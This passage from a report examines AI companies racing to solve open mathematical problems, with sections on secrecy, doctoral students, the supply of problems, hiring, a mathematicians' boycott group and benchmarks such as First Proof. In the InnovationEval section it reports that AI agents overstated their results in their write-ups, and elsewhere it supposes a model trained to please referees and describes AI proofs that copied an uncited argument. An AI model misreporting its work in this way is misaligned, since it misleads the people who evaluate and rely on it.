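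Doğan and Litt both think mathematicians can prevent the loss of understanding, and events in the weeks after the Riemann proof give that view some support. Doğan had asked why anyone should assume that AI would become extremely good at proving theorems while staying weak elsewhere. Within five days, Claude helped shorten its own proof to a small fraction of its original length, and Rubinstein used AI to write his guide. Neither effort has yet produced a full explanation, but AI is evidently useful for understanding proofs as well as finding them.

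### Whether the companies' race reduces understanding

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that understanding matters. The medallists also claim that companies reduce understanding by racing to solve famous problems. Whether that is true depends on what people would have learned without the race, and the evidence for it is mixed.

The evidence is strongest for haste. Buckmaster and Alpöge published their fluid results before writing them up properly because OpenAI was about to announce. The Riemann announcement also hurried the release of Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which he had written without AI. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft the same day, a year earlier than planned. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to identify problems in it. With another year, Masullo might have found these problems in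 private, though the models would presumably have found them whenever the draft appeared.

The wider harm also has a precedent, since mathematicians left foliations after Thurston's theorems. A company with thousands of agents could cause mathematicians to leave many subjects at once. So far, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis has had the opposite effect, and specialists have dropped other work to study it.

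That may be because it is the Riemann hypothesis. There will always be people willing to explain the solution to the most famous problem in mathematics, but few of OpenAI's 722 October papers are likely to fill a lecture theatre. There are not enough specialists to give each of them even a small part of the attention that the Riemann proof has received. The medallists' warning about mass production is therefore more convincing for the hundreds of lesser-known results than for the famous ones. It is also harder to test for these results, because if nobody reads a paper, nobody will notice which of its ideas were missed. The effect on students, who learn by working on such problems, is a separate question.

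The Riemann proof is also not a clear example of a company pursuing a benchmark. Anthropic employs Alpöge and benefited from the proof, which was announced a day after the company's stock-market debut. But he had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student, and he guided the work himself. He says the decision to publish so soon was his, and he rejects the cynical explanation of the timing. A university mathematician with the same model might have done much the same.

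The proof does show that a more readable version can take little time. Sernau's versions appeared five days after the original. They are still code, and a proper explanation will take much longer, but they gave people a far better place to start. Waiting those five days would have carried about a 1.4% risk of losing priority if a rival had been a year away on average, and about a 15% risk if a rival had been a month away. Claude could already make the proof more readable on 20 November, but Alpöge published without this step because he did not want to wait.

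## Effects on researchers, students and the supply of problems

The race between AI companies to solve open problems gives mathematicians outside those companies reasons to change whom they tell about unfinished ideas, which problems they give new students and whom they hire. Most of what is known about their response comes from interviews and personal accounts, and there is little quantitative data.

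### Sharing unfinished work

The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a comment by Terence Tao. Tao wrote that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem can now set off an enormous AI effort to "flatten it" before the original project has reached its full potential. He feared that this would give mathematicians reason to stop sharing promising directions, which would "reverse centuries of traditions of open science".

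Some secrecy is traditional in mathematics. Andrew Wiles kept his work on Fermat's Last Theorem quiet for years. But hiding a method may offer little protection against a company whose agents can search for it themselves. A mathematician would also have to hide that they were making progress, which the title of a conference talk can reveal.

A rough calculation shows how small a risk could keep people quiet. Suppose that discussing an early idea makes the finished work 10% more valuable, because listeners spot mistakes and suggest methods. Suppose also that a rival who hears about the idea finishes first with probability q, that the author then loses a share L of the work's value, and that nobody scoops an author who says nothing. Talking is worthwhile only if

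1.1 × (1 − qL) > 1,

which means that qL must be below about 9%. If coming second costs 21%, the drop in citations that Hill and Stein measured in structural biology, the author can accept a 43% risk of losing the race. If it costs 59%, as the scientists they asked had guessed, the limit is 15%. A doctoral student with a single project could lose nearly everything, and would do better to keep quiet once the risk passed 9%. The audience also gains from a talk, but the speaker has no selfish reason to count that, so people may stop talking when the field as a whole would still benefit.

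Publishing an unfinished method can help other researchers a great deal. Both groups in the Navier–Stokes dispute started from papers by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which presented a method that did not yet solve the problem. Neither group could have built on the method if Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had kept it private until it solved the problem.

How much mathematicians are holding back is hard to measure, because the talks they decide not to give leave no record. There is also little testimony. Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Brown University, repeated a story he had heard in an article for the Korean site iNews24 by 정 (2026), *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*. In the story, OpenAI picked up rumours about someone's research at a conference, solved the problem on an internal machine and then sought joint authorship with the researcher, who had long been working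 on it and flatly refused. Kwon named no individuals, and this may be a garbled version of Tristan Buckmaster's dispute with the company, but such a story can make people cautious whether or not it is true.

Reports of distrust in the companies' tools are similarly vague. In an article for a Ukrainian news site, Сизов (2026), *Ворожнеча OpenAI з математиками загострюється*, writes that mathematicians are becoming paranoid about whether their use of Codex has fed OpenAI's new models, but names only Buckmaster.

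Mathematics has become more sociable for Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and is among the most active contributors to Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. He told Quanta Magazine that he used to struggle alone in his room, but people now contact him with ideas and ask him to join them. In November 2025 he posted progress on a problem on the site, and Tao replied the same day with an objection, which van Doorn persuaded him to drop. But van Doorn has no academic job at stake, so posting an unfinished argument is much less risky for him than for a postdoc.

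### Problems for students

A supervisor looks for a problem that is new, hard enough to teach the student something and small enough for a beginner to finish in a year or two. Ideally it is also obscure, so that no stronger mathematician will solve it first. According to Computational Complexity's *Centaur Math* (2026), new doctoral students used to ask how they could compete with leading theorists such as Richard Karp and Avi Wigderson. The answer was that Karp and Wigderson had limited time, so a student could choose a problem they were not working on or think about one more deeply. Students now ask the same question about Claude and ChatGPT, and the old answer no longer works very well.

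A company can try thousands of obscure problems at once. The 372 problems in OpenAI's October results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro each, or the equivalent. A student who had already spent two years on one of them would have had no warning.

Supervisors can protect students by trying each problem on a model first, but the problems left over may be mostly too hard for the students. Suppose a supervisor has 20 possible problems, and a good student could solve ten of them in two years. A model solves eight of those ten and two of the harder ten. If the supervisor discards everything the model solved, ten problems are left, and the student could solve only two of them. The chance that a randomly chosen problem is within the student's reach has fallen from 50% to 20%.

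Students can use the models too, which puts more problems within their reach. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis, told Understanding AI that he pays $200 a month for Codex and uses it to search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review his drafts. He has a picture of the project and the methods he wants to use before he asks it to prove anything. He says he wants it to help him process his ideas faster, "rather than replace my own ideas".

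Neckrasov can work like this because he knows how to plan a project. Kwon is more worried about undergraduates and new doctoral students, who need to get stuck on exercises and work out how to solve them on their own. He told 정 that a student with a model at hand can easily get one answer to a question that has several, and so miss the chance to consider it from different angles. This applies to textbook exercises as much as to research, so it would remain a problem even if companies stopped working on open problems.

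The race does more direct harm to a student's record. A solved problem can still be excellent practice for a student who doesn't look up the answer, but it can't provide the new theorem that a thesis normally needs. Universities have some control over that requirement. A department could award a doctorate for the first readable account of one of the hundreds of AI-generated proofs that now exist. The student would learn a great deal from writing it, though perhaps not how to find a proof, and a newer model might produce a readable account first.

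In Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026), a group of symplectic geometers calls PhD students the people most affected by AI in mathematics, "both professionally and psychologically". They accept AI as a tool but insist that mathematicians decide which questions are important, and they concede that their advice may soon be obsolete. A month earlier, 24 mathematicians met at Harvard, heard from a panel of graduate students and postdocs, and recommended changes to doctoral programmes. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) presents their recommendations as a starting point for each department's own discussions.

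These accounts come from people who know students well. Jeremy Avigad, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, likewise told Understanding AI that early-career mathematicians are generally more anxious because they are less established. None of the accounts includes figures for applications, dropouts or unfinished theses. Useful figures could hardly exist yet, because most of the events that would discourage people happened after May 2026, and the next application deadlines were still approaching in October.

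### Are good problems running out?

In the comment that Willison quoted, Tao also repeated his argument that companies are mining the collection of good, fruitful problems in a "non-renewable fashion", so that such problems may become scarce. If agents publish the answer within a week, people may never find the methods and further questions that years of work on the problem would have given them. Sang-il Oum, a discrete mathematician at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, has a similar fear. He told 정 that researchers who run models on large numbers of problems and solve a few could cut off the field's seedlings and leave a wasteland.

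Whether problems run out depends on how quickly new ones appear. Let S be the number of good open problems at the start of a year. Mathematicians and AI together solve a share a of them, each solution leads to r good new problems, and another n arise in other ways, such as from physics or from someone's curiosity. The stock a year later is

S − aS + raS + n.

If r is less than 1, the stock eventually settles at n / (a(1 − r)). The numbers in the table are all invented. The stock starts at 1,000 and is stable until AI raises the share solved each year from 5% to 25%.

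| Situation | Share solved each year | New problems per solution | Other new problems each year | Stock after 5 years | Stock in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5% | 0.5 | 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI solves problems, and people follow up as before | 25% | 0.5 | 25 | 610 | 200 |
| AI solves problems, and people rarely follow up | 25% | 0.1 | 25 | 360 | 111 |
| Each solution leads to one new problem | 25% | 1 | 25 | 1,125 | Grows without limit |
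| AI also poses 100 good problems a year | 25% | 0.5 | 125 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the second row, 250 problems are solved in the first year and only 150 new ones replace them. The stock never reaches zero, because there are fewer problems left to solve each year, but it ends up at a fifth of its old size. A fishery is therefore a better comparison than a mine, since overfishing can shrink a fish population without wiping it out.

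The third and fourth rows differ only in r, the number of good new problems each solution produces. r probably depends on people, because somebody has to understand a proof well enough to see what to ask next. If Tao is right that the race cuts projects short, it lowers r while raising a. The hurried, poorly explained papers that the Fields medallists complained about would also lower r.

The best figures on how fast problems are being solved come from Bloom's website, where 111 problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025, according to Quanta Magazine. That is between five and six a month, though in some cases somebody had only found or checked an old proof. In the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark, a much shorter and harder list, 17 of the 68 conjectures were resolved in about three months in 2026. That is also between five and six a month, though many of the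 17 resolutions came in a single release.

These figures are only half of what the model needs, because there is no comparable count of new problems. Erdős can no longer add to his list, so Tao's word "non-renewable" is literally true of the problems on it, but living mathematicians keep posing questions in every field.

Mathematicians may also lose interest in a problem before anyone has solved it. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more. "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore," he told Quanta Magazine. More than 600 of the problems were still open when he lost interest, though van Doorn still finds them worth working on.

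### New questions from solutions and from models

The most common reply to Tao is that solutions raise new questions. The unit distance result is a good test of this, because people have had since May to follow it up. Quanta lists other important problems that were solved with related techniques, but those solutions reduce the supply of open problems. The result did raise at least one new question, because it ruled out Erdős's answer and mathematicians now have to find the true rate of growth, which could lie anywhere between the new construction and the old upper limit.

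Bloom started his site partly to find out which of Erdős's more obscure questions modern methods could solve, and he hoped that solving them would leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". AI has helped solve the obscure questions, but the results on FrontierMath Erdős suggest that it is also solving problems in the core.

Models may learn to pose problems as well. Several mathematicians told Understanding AI that AI would not be good at building theories, which requires new definitions and frameworks. Jacob Tsimerman doubted this, because people had earlier said that language models would never do mathematics, and then that they might solve competition problems but never do research. A model can already print a million conjectures easily, but picking out the few whose answers would lead to further results is harder, and it's unclear who would do this. Etingof and Gerovitch expect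 mathematicians to go on formulating and ranking questions, but they accept that AI may eventually do this better too. The symplectic geometers think that people must remain the sole judges of what is interesting, however capable AI becomes. Under that rule, models could supply problems only as fast as people could read them.

Other replies deny that open problems are the resource that matters. Daniel Litt imagines a library that holds a proof of every theorem and has excellent guides to explain them. He thinks mathematicians would be "unbelievably excited" and would start asking questions at once, because nobody would understand the proofs yet. William Thurston made the same point in 2010, when he told an insecure undergraduate, "There is no way to run out of ideas in need of clarification". On this view the race creates more work, since every unexplained proof is something new to explain,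 though not more of the work that universities have usually paid for.

### Careers after the "theorem economy"

The advice to the undergraduate appears in *The fall of the theorem economy*, an essay by David Bessis about how mathematicians earn their living. Bessis left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company. He argues that mathematicians created value by introducing new concepts, but that "only theorems could put bread on the table".

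His evidence is his own career. He worked out new definitions in an area of group theory in a preprint that he never submitted to a journal. He considers this his most innovative work, and says the theorems followed easily once the definitions were right. He then used one of the definitions to settle a well-known problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, and this second paper permanently raised his standing. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician.

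The arrangement gave definitions too little credit, but Bessis thinks it worked, because the same people usually produced both definitions and theorems. He compares solving a big conjecture to a cryptographic proof, in which a person shows that they know a secret by doing something that would be practically impossible without it. A committee that could not judge a candidate's new concepts could still see that the candidate had solved a hard problem, and infer that the concepts were good. With AI, solving a hard problem no longer supports that inference. The Fields medallists' declaration rests on much the same premise, but Bessis applies it to jobs, arguing that nobody has a reliable way to pay mathematicians for concepts once theorems are easy to produce.

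He also gives an example from before the AI boom of how announcing a result can stop people from explaining it. On the last slide of his final conference talk, he stated a theorem without writing out the proof, hoping that a younger mathematician would develop it. As far as he knows, nobody did, and he concluded that by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". The same could happen to OpenAI's less famous theorems.

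Etingof and Gerovitch recommend moving away from an "ownership culture", which would let committees reward what they call intellectual agency. This includes deep understanding, judgement and the ability to communicate, and they want committees to look for it in sustained discussion with candidates. They also outline research laboratories in which people think together and check what AI produces. Colleagues there would see what a young mathematician contributed, even if it never became a theorem with that person's name on it.

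*The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), a paper written partly as a conversation, similarly predicts that departments will hire people who add to human understanding of mathematics and communicate it well. It calls this the "Hiring Value Theorem", argues that a committee would have no reason to make an offer to anyone who did neither, and jokingly adds that future hiring seasons will prove or refute it. In October, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and also recommended that academic incentives change as the value of different kinds of work changes. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) encourages departments to start on the hiring proposals now, while acknowledging that they may temporarily give staff more to do.

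That extra work could be considerable. If 300 people apply for a post and three professors question each of them for two hours, one appointment takes 1,800 hours of professors' time. A shortlist of 20 would need only 120 hours, but the department would have to choose the shortlist first, most obviously by looking at papers. Departments would therefore probably still use publications to decide whom to interview, and use sustained discussion to choose among those candidates.

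Fairness is a more serious concern. Bessis grants that the old system reduced arbitrariness and helped mathematicians guard against nepotism, because a theorem is true no matter who proved it. A committee that judges understanding in conversation may favour people who are confident, fluent in English or already known to its members. An outsider such as van Doorn could impress Tao with a correct argument on a website but might never be offered the two-hour interview.

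Better hiring criteria will not help if there are fewer posts. Understanding AI reports that two critics of the industry, Michael Harris and Rodrigo Ochigame, pointed to a White House report that argued for moving resources away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. Etingof and Gerovitch are more hopeful about jobs. They point out that donors have endowed many posts specifically for mathematics, that universities change their teaching slowly, and that people with mathematics doctorates have always found good work elsewhere. They also admit that long-term predictions mean little at the moment, and that some young people are already having second thoughts. So far there are only arguments and proposals about hiring, with no results from a department that has tried them.

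### The Association for Human Mathematics

Some mathematicians are resisting AI companies. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), or AHM, launched in the week of the Navier–Stokes news, though Howlett reports that its organisers had begun work earlier. It describes itself as run collectively by mathematicians at all career stages, and its launch announcement names no founders. It says it aims to protect mathematics and mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies". It accuses the industry of using mathematics to advertise its products regardless of the consequences, and says that students are losing the chance to understand the subject deeply.

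Anyone in the research community from graduate student upwards can join for free by making two public commitments. Members promise not to give commercial AI companies technical labour, mathematical knowledge, consultation or publicity, and not to publish AI-generated mathematical texts, including referee reports and lecture notes. They can also join an "AI-free caucus" by committing not to use AI models in their research at all.

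By 8 October the Association for Human Mathematics' *Members* page listed 808 people, 532 of them in the caucus. Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026) reported 1,008 members two weeks later, with 654 in the caucus. These are among the few hard numbers on how mathematicians have responded. The roughly 35% of members outside the caucus have kept the option of using AI in research, so they object more to the companies, or to AI-written papers, than to the technology. Many more people had signed the Fields medallists' declaration, 7,200 by mid-September, but signing it did not commit them to giving anything up.

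The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) has set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policies. Its most visible action has been a statement on 7 October, the day after OpenAI released its 722 papers. In *Statements* (2026), the AHM's communications group called the release "a demonstration of power", urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, and rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advances mathematics. OpenAI had disclosed how many problems it attempted, which critics had wanted from earlier announcements, but the AHM objects to testing unreleased models on advanced problems at all.

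If many specialists joined the boycott, companies would lose expert help and endorsements, but it would also be harder to check quickly whether their announcements are accurate. The nine mathematicians who checked and explained the unit distance proof gave OpenAI mathematical knowledge and, in some cases, praise it could use, both of which the AHM's members have promised to withhold. They also gave the public a clearer proof and some frank criticism of the company.

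Tao reposted the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) as a guest post on his blog. Less than three weeks later, he announced the repository where volunteers annotate OpenAI's papers and fix their citations. An AHM member who helped there would arguably be doing unpaid work for OpenAI, but would also be restoring credit to the people whose ideas its model had used.

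## Ways to test models without racing for open problems

Many mathematicians want to find out what the models can do, if only to tell students what to expect, without taking unsolved problems from the people working on them. One way is to ask the models questions that somebody has already answered in private.

### First Proof

A mathematician writing a long paper usually proves several lemmas, small theorems needed for the main one, and may be the only person who knows the proofs for some months. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) used unpublished results like these to test AI. On 5 February 2026, the eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research that they had already answered, each with a proof of about five pages or less. They also uploaded the proofs in encrypted form and released them just before midnight on 13 February. Andrew Sutherland of the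 Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was not involved, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI*) that it seemed a much better experiment than any he had seen.

A model cannot have memorised a proof that has never left its author's computer. A smaller risk is that questions leak while they are being chosen, because the organisers first tried about 20 of them on public models to see which were too easy. They turned off the setting that lets companies train on chats, but noted that Google would still keep the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. In later tests, contributors used a service that retained nothing.

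First Proof covers only the last stage of research, after somebody has chosen the question and found the right definitions. The organisers acknowledge this and say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether a model can pose a good question or build a theory.

### Disputes in the first round

In the first round, anyone could try the questions with any model for about a week, and the organisers did not grade the answers. *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best public models had solved two of the ten questions in the organisers' own trials, and that outside groups using public models solved only one more. OpenAI and Google DeepMind together appeared to have solved eight. Their models might have been better, but they might also have had help.

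OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the work as done with "limited human supervision". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, and asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts commented. They also passed text between the model and ChatGPT, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that this process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation. It believed at least five proofs were probably correct, and had withdrawn a sixth after reading the official commentary.

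Google's team gave its agent, Aletheia, the FirstProof questions unchanged and did not intervene while it worked. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) count six solutions. But they ran two versions of the agent and admit using their own expertise to choose the better answer to each question. They emailed their solutions to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, so the organisers could confirm that Aletheia had not seen the official answers.

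The experts disagreed about one of the six, on smoothing a type of surface made of flat faces. Five of the seven whom Google consulted called it correct, while two thought it left out too much detail. According to Feng and colleagues, nobody found an error. The disagreement was over how much a proof may leave to the reader and still be "publishable after minor revisions", the standard Google had adopted.

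Real errors could also be hard to find. One of Aletheia's two answers to Problem 7 contained a fatal mistake. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, acting as a grader, had difficulty pinpointing it. Daniel Litt told Howlett that the models had solved perhaps eight problems but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

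### Rounds run by the organisers

For the second round, in June, First Proof ran every system itself. It accepted only publicly available models and harnesses, programs that call such models many times to plan, draft and check an answer (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at ten new questions, with no human input. About 30 specialists then graded the answers, which carried code names. They counted a mistake as minor if they would trust another expert's correction without checking it.

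The third round, in October, followed the same plan with longer proofs and stricter scoring. The table gives the main results, including those published in *First Proof* (2026) and *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

| Round | System | Solved out of 10 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI's internal model | At least 5 | OpenAI, with advice from experts |
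| February | Google's Aletheia | 6, one of them disputed | Experts whom Google consulted |
| June | ProofCouncil, an academic harness | 7 | First Proof's referees |
| June | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | First Proof's referees |
| October | ProofCouncil | 9 | First Proof's referees |
| October | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | First Proof's referees |
| October | MerLean, an academic harness | 4 | First Proof's referees |
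| October | Siege, Anthropic's harness for Claude Opus 5.5 | 3, with 5 left blank | First Proof's referees |
| October | Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 | First Proof's referees |

Two other academic systems, from Princeton and the University of California, Los Angeles, took part in June but solved nothing that ProofCouncil had missed. The Princeton team reported that a software fault had spoiled at least four of its model calls. A single attempt gives every system the same chance, but the result can depend as much on the reliability of the software as on the model's mathematics.

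The improvement from June to October is harder to interpret than it looks in the table, because both the questions and the scoring changed. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine people behind the Los Angeles system, warns against pooling the two rounds for this reason. Ten questions is also a very small sample. If each system's results were a random sample of its performance, ProofCouncil's nine successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 98% for its true success rate, and Astra's seven would give about 40% to 89%. The test can therefore distinguish either system from Humanize, but it can hardly distinguish the two from each other.

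The costs differed much more clearly. In October, Astra used $36 of computing and ProofCouncil, which relies mainly on Astra, used $1,888, so the two additional solutions cost more than $900 each. A company that reported only the nine solutions would leave out their cost, which a mathematician without a large budget needs to know.

### What the questions showed

Before the tests, each contributor to the June round wrote a statement about what was new in their argument and how hard they thought the question was. Richard Schwartz of Brown University had adapted a question from his published proof about paper Möbius bands, the loops made by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and joining its ends. He had shown that the strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof, he changed the setting so that a model could not simply cite his theorem, and wrote that he would be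 "wildly impressed" by a correct solution unlike his own.

Three systems answered the question, all by translating Schwartz's published argument into the new setting. Two did not cite his paper, although one of them followed it line by line in places and both kept his labels for the points. A referee would have rejected a human paper for this. All three still passed under the June rules, because a correct proof could not receive less than "minor revisions" however bad its citations were. In October the referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

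The time people had spent on a question was a poor guide to how well the systems would do on it. Larry Guth of MIT estimated that his question, on maps between four-dimensional boxes, had taken him two weeks at a third of his working time. No system made substantial progress on it. Another question, about a randomly disturbed version of the heat equation, had taken a group of specialists four to five weeks. One system solved it by a different method, which impressed the referees.

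### What First Proof protects, and what it costs

Since the contributors already have proofs, a model that answers a question does not take the result from anyone. The contributors do take a small risk with the larger papers their questions come from. One June question came from a forthcoming paper on the Neumann–Zagier conjecture, and its authors had to say so publicly before releasing it. Because a rumour is now enough to start a search, some people may prefer to contribute a lemma whose purpose is less obvious. Publishing a dated solution does, however, help establish priority for the lemma itself.

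The organisers publish the questions, the answers, the referees' reports and the systems' logs, so anyone can check the grading, but nobody can reuse the questions. Other groups keep their questions secret so they can reuse them, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds the answers. FrontierMath did this with its original collection of problems, which OpenAI funded, and OpenAI has access to some of the problems and solutions.

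People can still practise on an old First Proof round. *Continual Graph Memory* describes running another system, without internet access, on the October questions after the answers were public. A second language model compared the results with the published answers but did not check the proofs, so its grades are weaker evidence than the referees' scores.

A typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable new questions a year, and each question needs about three referees per round, so a test with 100 questions would need about 300 specialists. First Proof also has to keep making the questions harder. The limit on the length of the human proof rose from five pages to eight and then twelve, but in October some system solved every question, leaving little room to measure further progress at that level.

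First Proof is funded partly by companies whose models it tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have made unrestricted donations, though the organisers say none of this money pays the editors or directors. Contributors to the June round also promised not to work or consult for AI companies from March to September.

### Recent results that a model has not seen

Testing a model on published results takes fewer resources, provided the results appeared after the model finished training. The tester gives the model the question without the paper and compares its answer with the published one. RealMath, for example, collects theorems from papers posted after a model's training cutoff, choosing those with short answers that a program can mark. This choice favours fields such as probability and statistics, where many theorems give a formula or a number.

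*TCSAlgBench* (2026) tests AI systems on writing full proofs in theoretical computer science. A system receives a theorem with all the definitions it needs and may consult a library of earlier results that excludes the theorem's source paper. Language models judge the proofs, and experts audit selected cases. The testers can draw new batches of questions from new papers, but the scores depend on how reliable the judges are. On the Unsolved Questions benchmark, even the best panel of model judges was wrong about most of the answers it accepted.

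Epoch AI used a hidden result to test something closer to invention. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test called InnovationEval, which asks agents to find a better way to train a language model. The hidden result was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could run experiments, using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Epoch AI measured their success as a share of the human method's gain:

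(agent's score − starting score) / (SDPO's score − starting score).

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement over the starting score, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If SDPO had raised the score from 50 to 60, the two models would have scored 51.5 and 50.2. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups, which is a good reason to use a test whose score does not depend on the write-up.

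This design gives partial credit, whereas a proof of half a theorem may be worth very little. It also lets agents find a different method from the human one. But SDPO is one method in one field, so the low scores might partly reflect that choice. Two newer models did better than the first pair, but their training had already covered SDPO, so Epoch AI could no longer tell how much they had discovered independently. A hidden-result test therefore stops working for new models once companies train them on the paper.

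Some human results are difficult to reduce to a score. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes Princeton's CRUX project, in which researchers grade papers that AI agents write about a question the researchers have already studied themselves. The researchers rejected the agents' papers. Members of the CRUX team had recorded their predictions before the runs, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that a task had been easy.

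None of these tests threatens anyone's priority, because people have already published the results. The tests also produce little new mathematics, apart from the occasional new proof.

### A model that stops in 1911

Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Albert Einstein finished the theory in 1915, so the model would have to reproduce about four years of his work.

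The idea is appealing because it tests whether a model can build a theory, which First Proof does not test. Physicists in 1911 had most of the clues. They knew special relativity, and they knew that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein had already argued that gravity should bend light, although his prediction that year was half the correct value. The mathematics of curved space had existed for decades. Nobody had yet combined these into equations for gravity, and modern physicists could easily recognise the right equations if a model wrote them down.

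Keeping later knowledge out would be hard. A scanned book from 1905 may have a modern introduction, and a digital archive may label an old paper with later terms. The tester could also give the answer away with a prompt such as "find a theory of gravity based on curved space-time". Even asking the model to work on gravity would reveal which of the many puzzles of 1911 would soon be solved.

A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1911 than companies use to train current models, so the model might fail because it was generally weak. Testers could compare it with another model trained on the same amount of modern text, but they would have to pay for two models. The result would apply to a way of training models, not directly to a product such as Claude or ChatGPT.

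Once built, the model could attempt more than one discovery, which would help to separate ability from luck. In a similar test for mathematics, researchers might train a model on text that stops in 1930 and ask it whether every true statement about whole numbers has a proof in a suitable system of axioms. Kurt Gödel published the answer, which is no, in 1931, so nobody living would lose priority to the model.

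### Changing what counts as a solution

All these tests could keep their current questions but require more than a correct answer. In *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) repeats the Fields medallists' point that solving problems has become a poor proxy for the real goals of mathematics. He has also proposed labelling some problems "analysis-required". Judging by the name, solvers would presumably have to explain what their proof reveals as well as provide it.

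The label would take almost no effort to add to a list such as Thomas Bloom's, and it would change what a solver has to do to earn full credit. Giving less credit for a Lean file without an explanation would steer researchers, as adjusted rewards do in Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren's model. A company could still announce the file to journalists, who may not care about the label. Mathematicians would also have to agree on who decides whether an explanation is good enough, and a proof with a weak one might still discourage others from working on the problem.

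Henry Cohn, who did the sphere packing work with Noam Elkies that OpenAI's model built on in August, gives a practical reason for wanting the analysis. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026), he argues that people cannot just ask mathematicians for the answers they need and skip the explanations, because without the relevant understanding they cannot work out what to ask. If he is right, even people who care only about applications should want more than a stream of correct theorems.

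First Proof's October scores show that referees can grade explanations, at least roughly. The referees judged the citations adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition, even though nine out of ten were correct. In June, referees had complained that the systems explained routine steps meticulously and hurried through the difficult ones. The scores would be more convincing if testers also checked what readers had learned, for example by asking several graduate students to adapt a proof to a related question. A model trained to please referees might write prose that looks clear but doesn't help readers do this.

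New methods are harder to score. One June question, from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov at ETH Zürich, concerned numbers w₁, …, wₘ that are at least zero and add up to 1. Each number is included in a sum with probability p, independently of the others. For which p is the
probability that the sum is at least p always at least p, whatever the numbers? The two mathematicians had noticed a link to a well-known conjecture about sums, which let them prove the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed this link but proved the inequality for p = 1/k and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. The 2/k result appeared to be new. A mark for correctness would not record that ProofCouncil had found mathematics its examiners did not have, or that it had missed the idea they considered most important.

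A system's usefulness depends on how often it is wrong as well as how often it is right, because somebody has to read the wrong answers. In October, First Proof scored correctness from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, an answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, so a system should leave a question blank when p is below 50%. Siege left five questions blank and got three of the other five right. MerLean got four right out of ten. If a mathematician needed five hours to check each proof, Siege would require about eight hours of reading for each correct proof, compared with 12.5 for MerLean. Press reports tend to give only the number solved, which makes MerLean look better. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would accept fewer answers in exchange for more reliable ones, and they designed Aletheia to return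 nothing when it had no solution it rated as reliable.

### Rules for attempts on open problems

Some companies will keep attempting open problems even if other tests exist, because solving one shows something about a model that an exam cannot. Mathematicians could limit the damage by asking companies to attempt only problems that someone has offered. A person who has been stuck on a problem for years might be delighted to see a machine solve it. FrontierMath: Open Problems already partly follows this approach, because working mathematicians propose its questions.

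Consent has limits, since nobody owns an open problem. The person who offers it may not know that a student elsewhere has spent two years on it, and some people who posed problems, such as Paul Erdős, have died and can't be asked. A public list could give others a few weeks to object before a company started, though anyone who objected would reveal that they were working on the problem. Tests on offered problems would also be a weaker measure of a model's general ability, because people might mainly offer problems they no longer expected to solve themselves.

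Registering attempts in advance addresses a different fault, the habit of announcing successes without saying how many problems the model tried. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients, which makes failed trials harder to hide. Before a run, an AI company could likewise register its list of problems, the model, the spending limit and the number of attempts.

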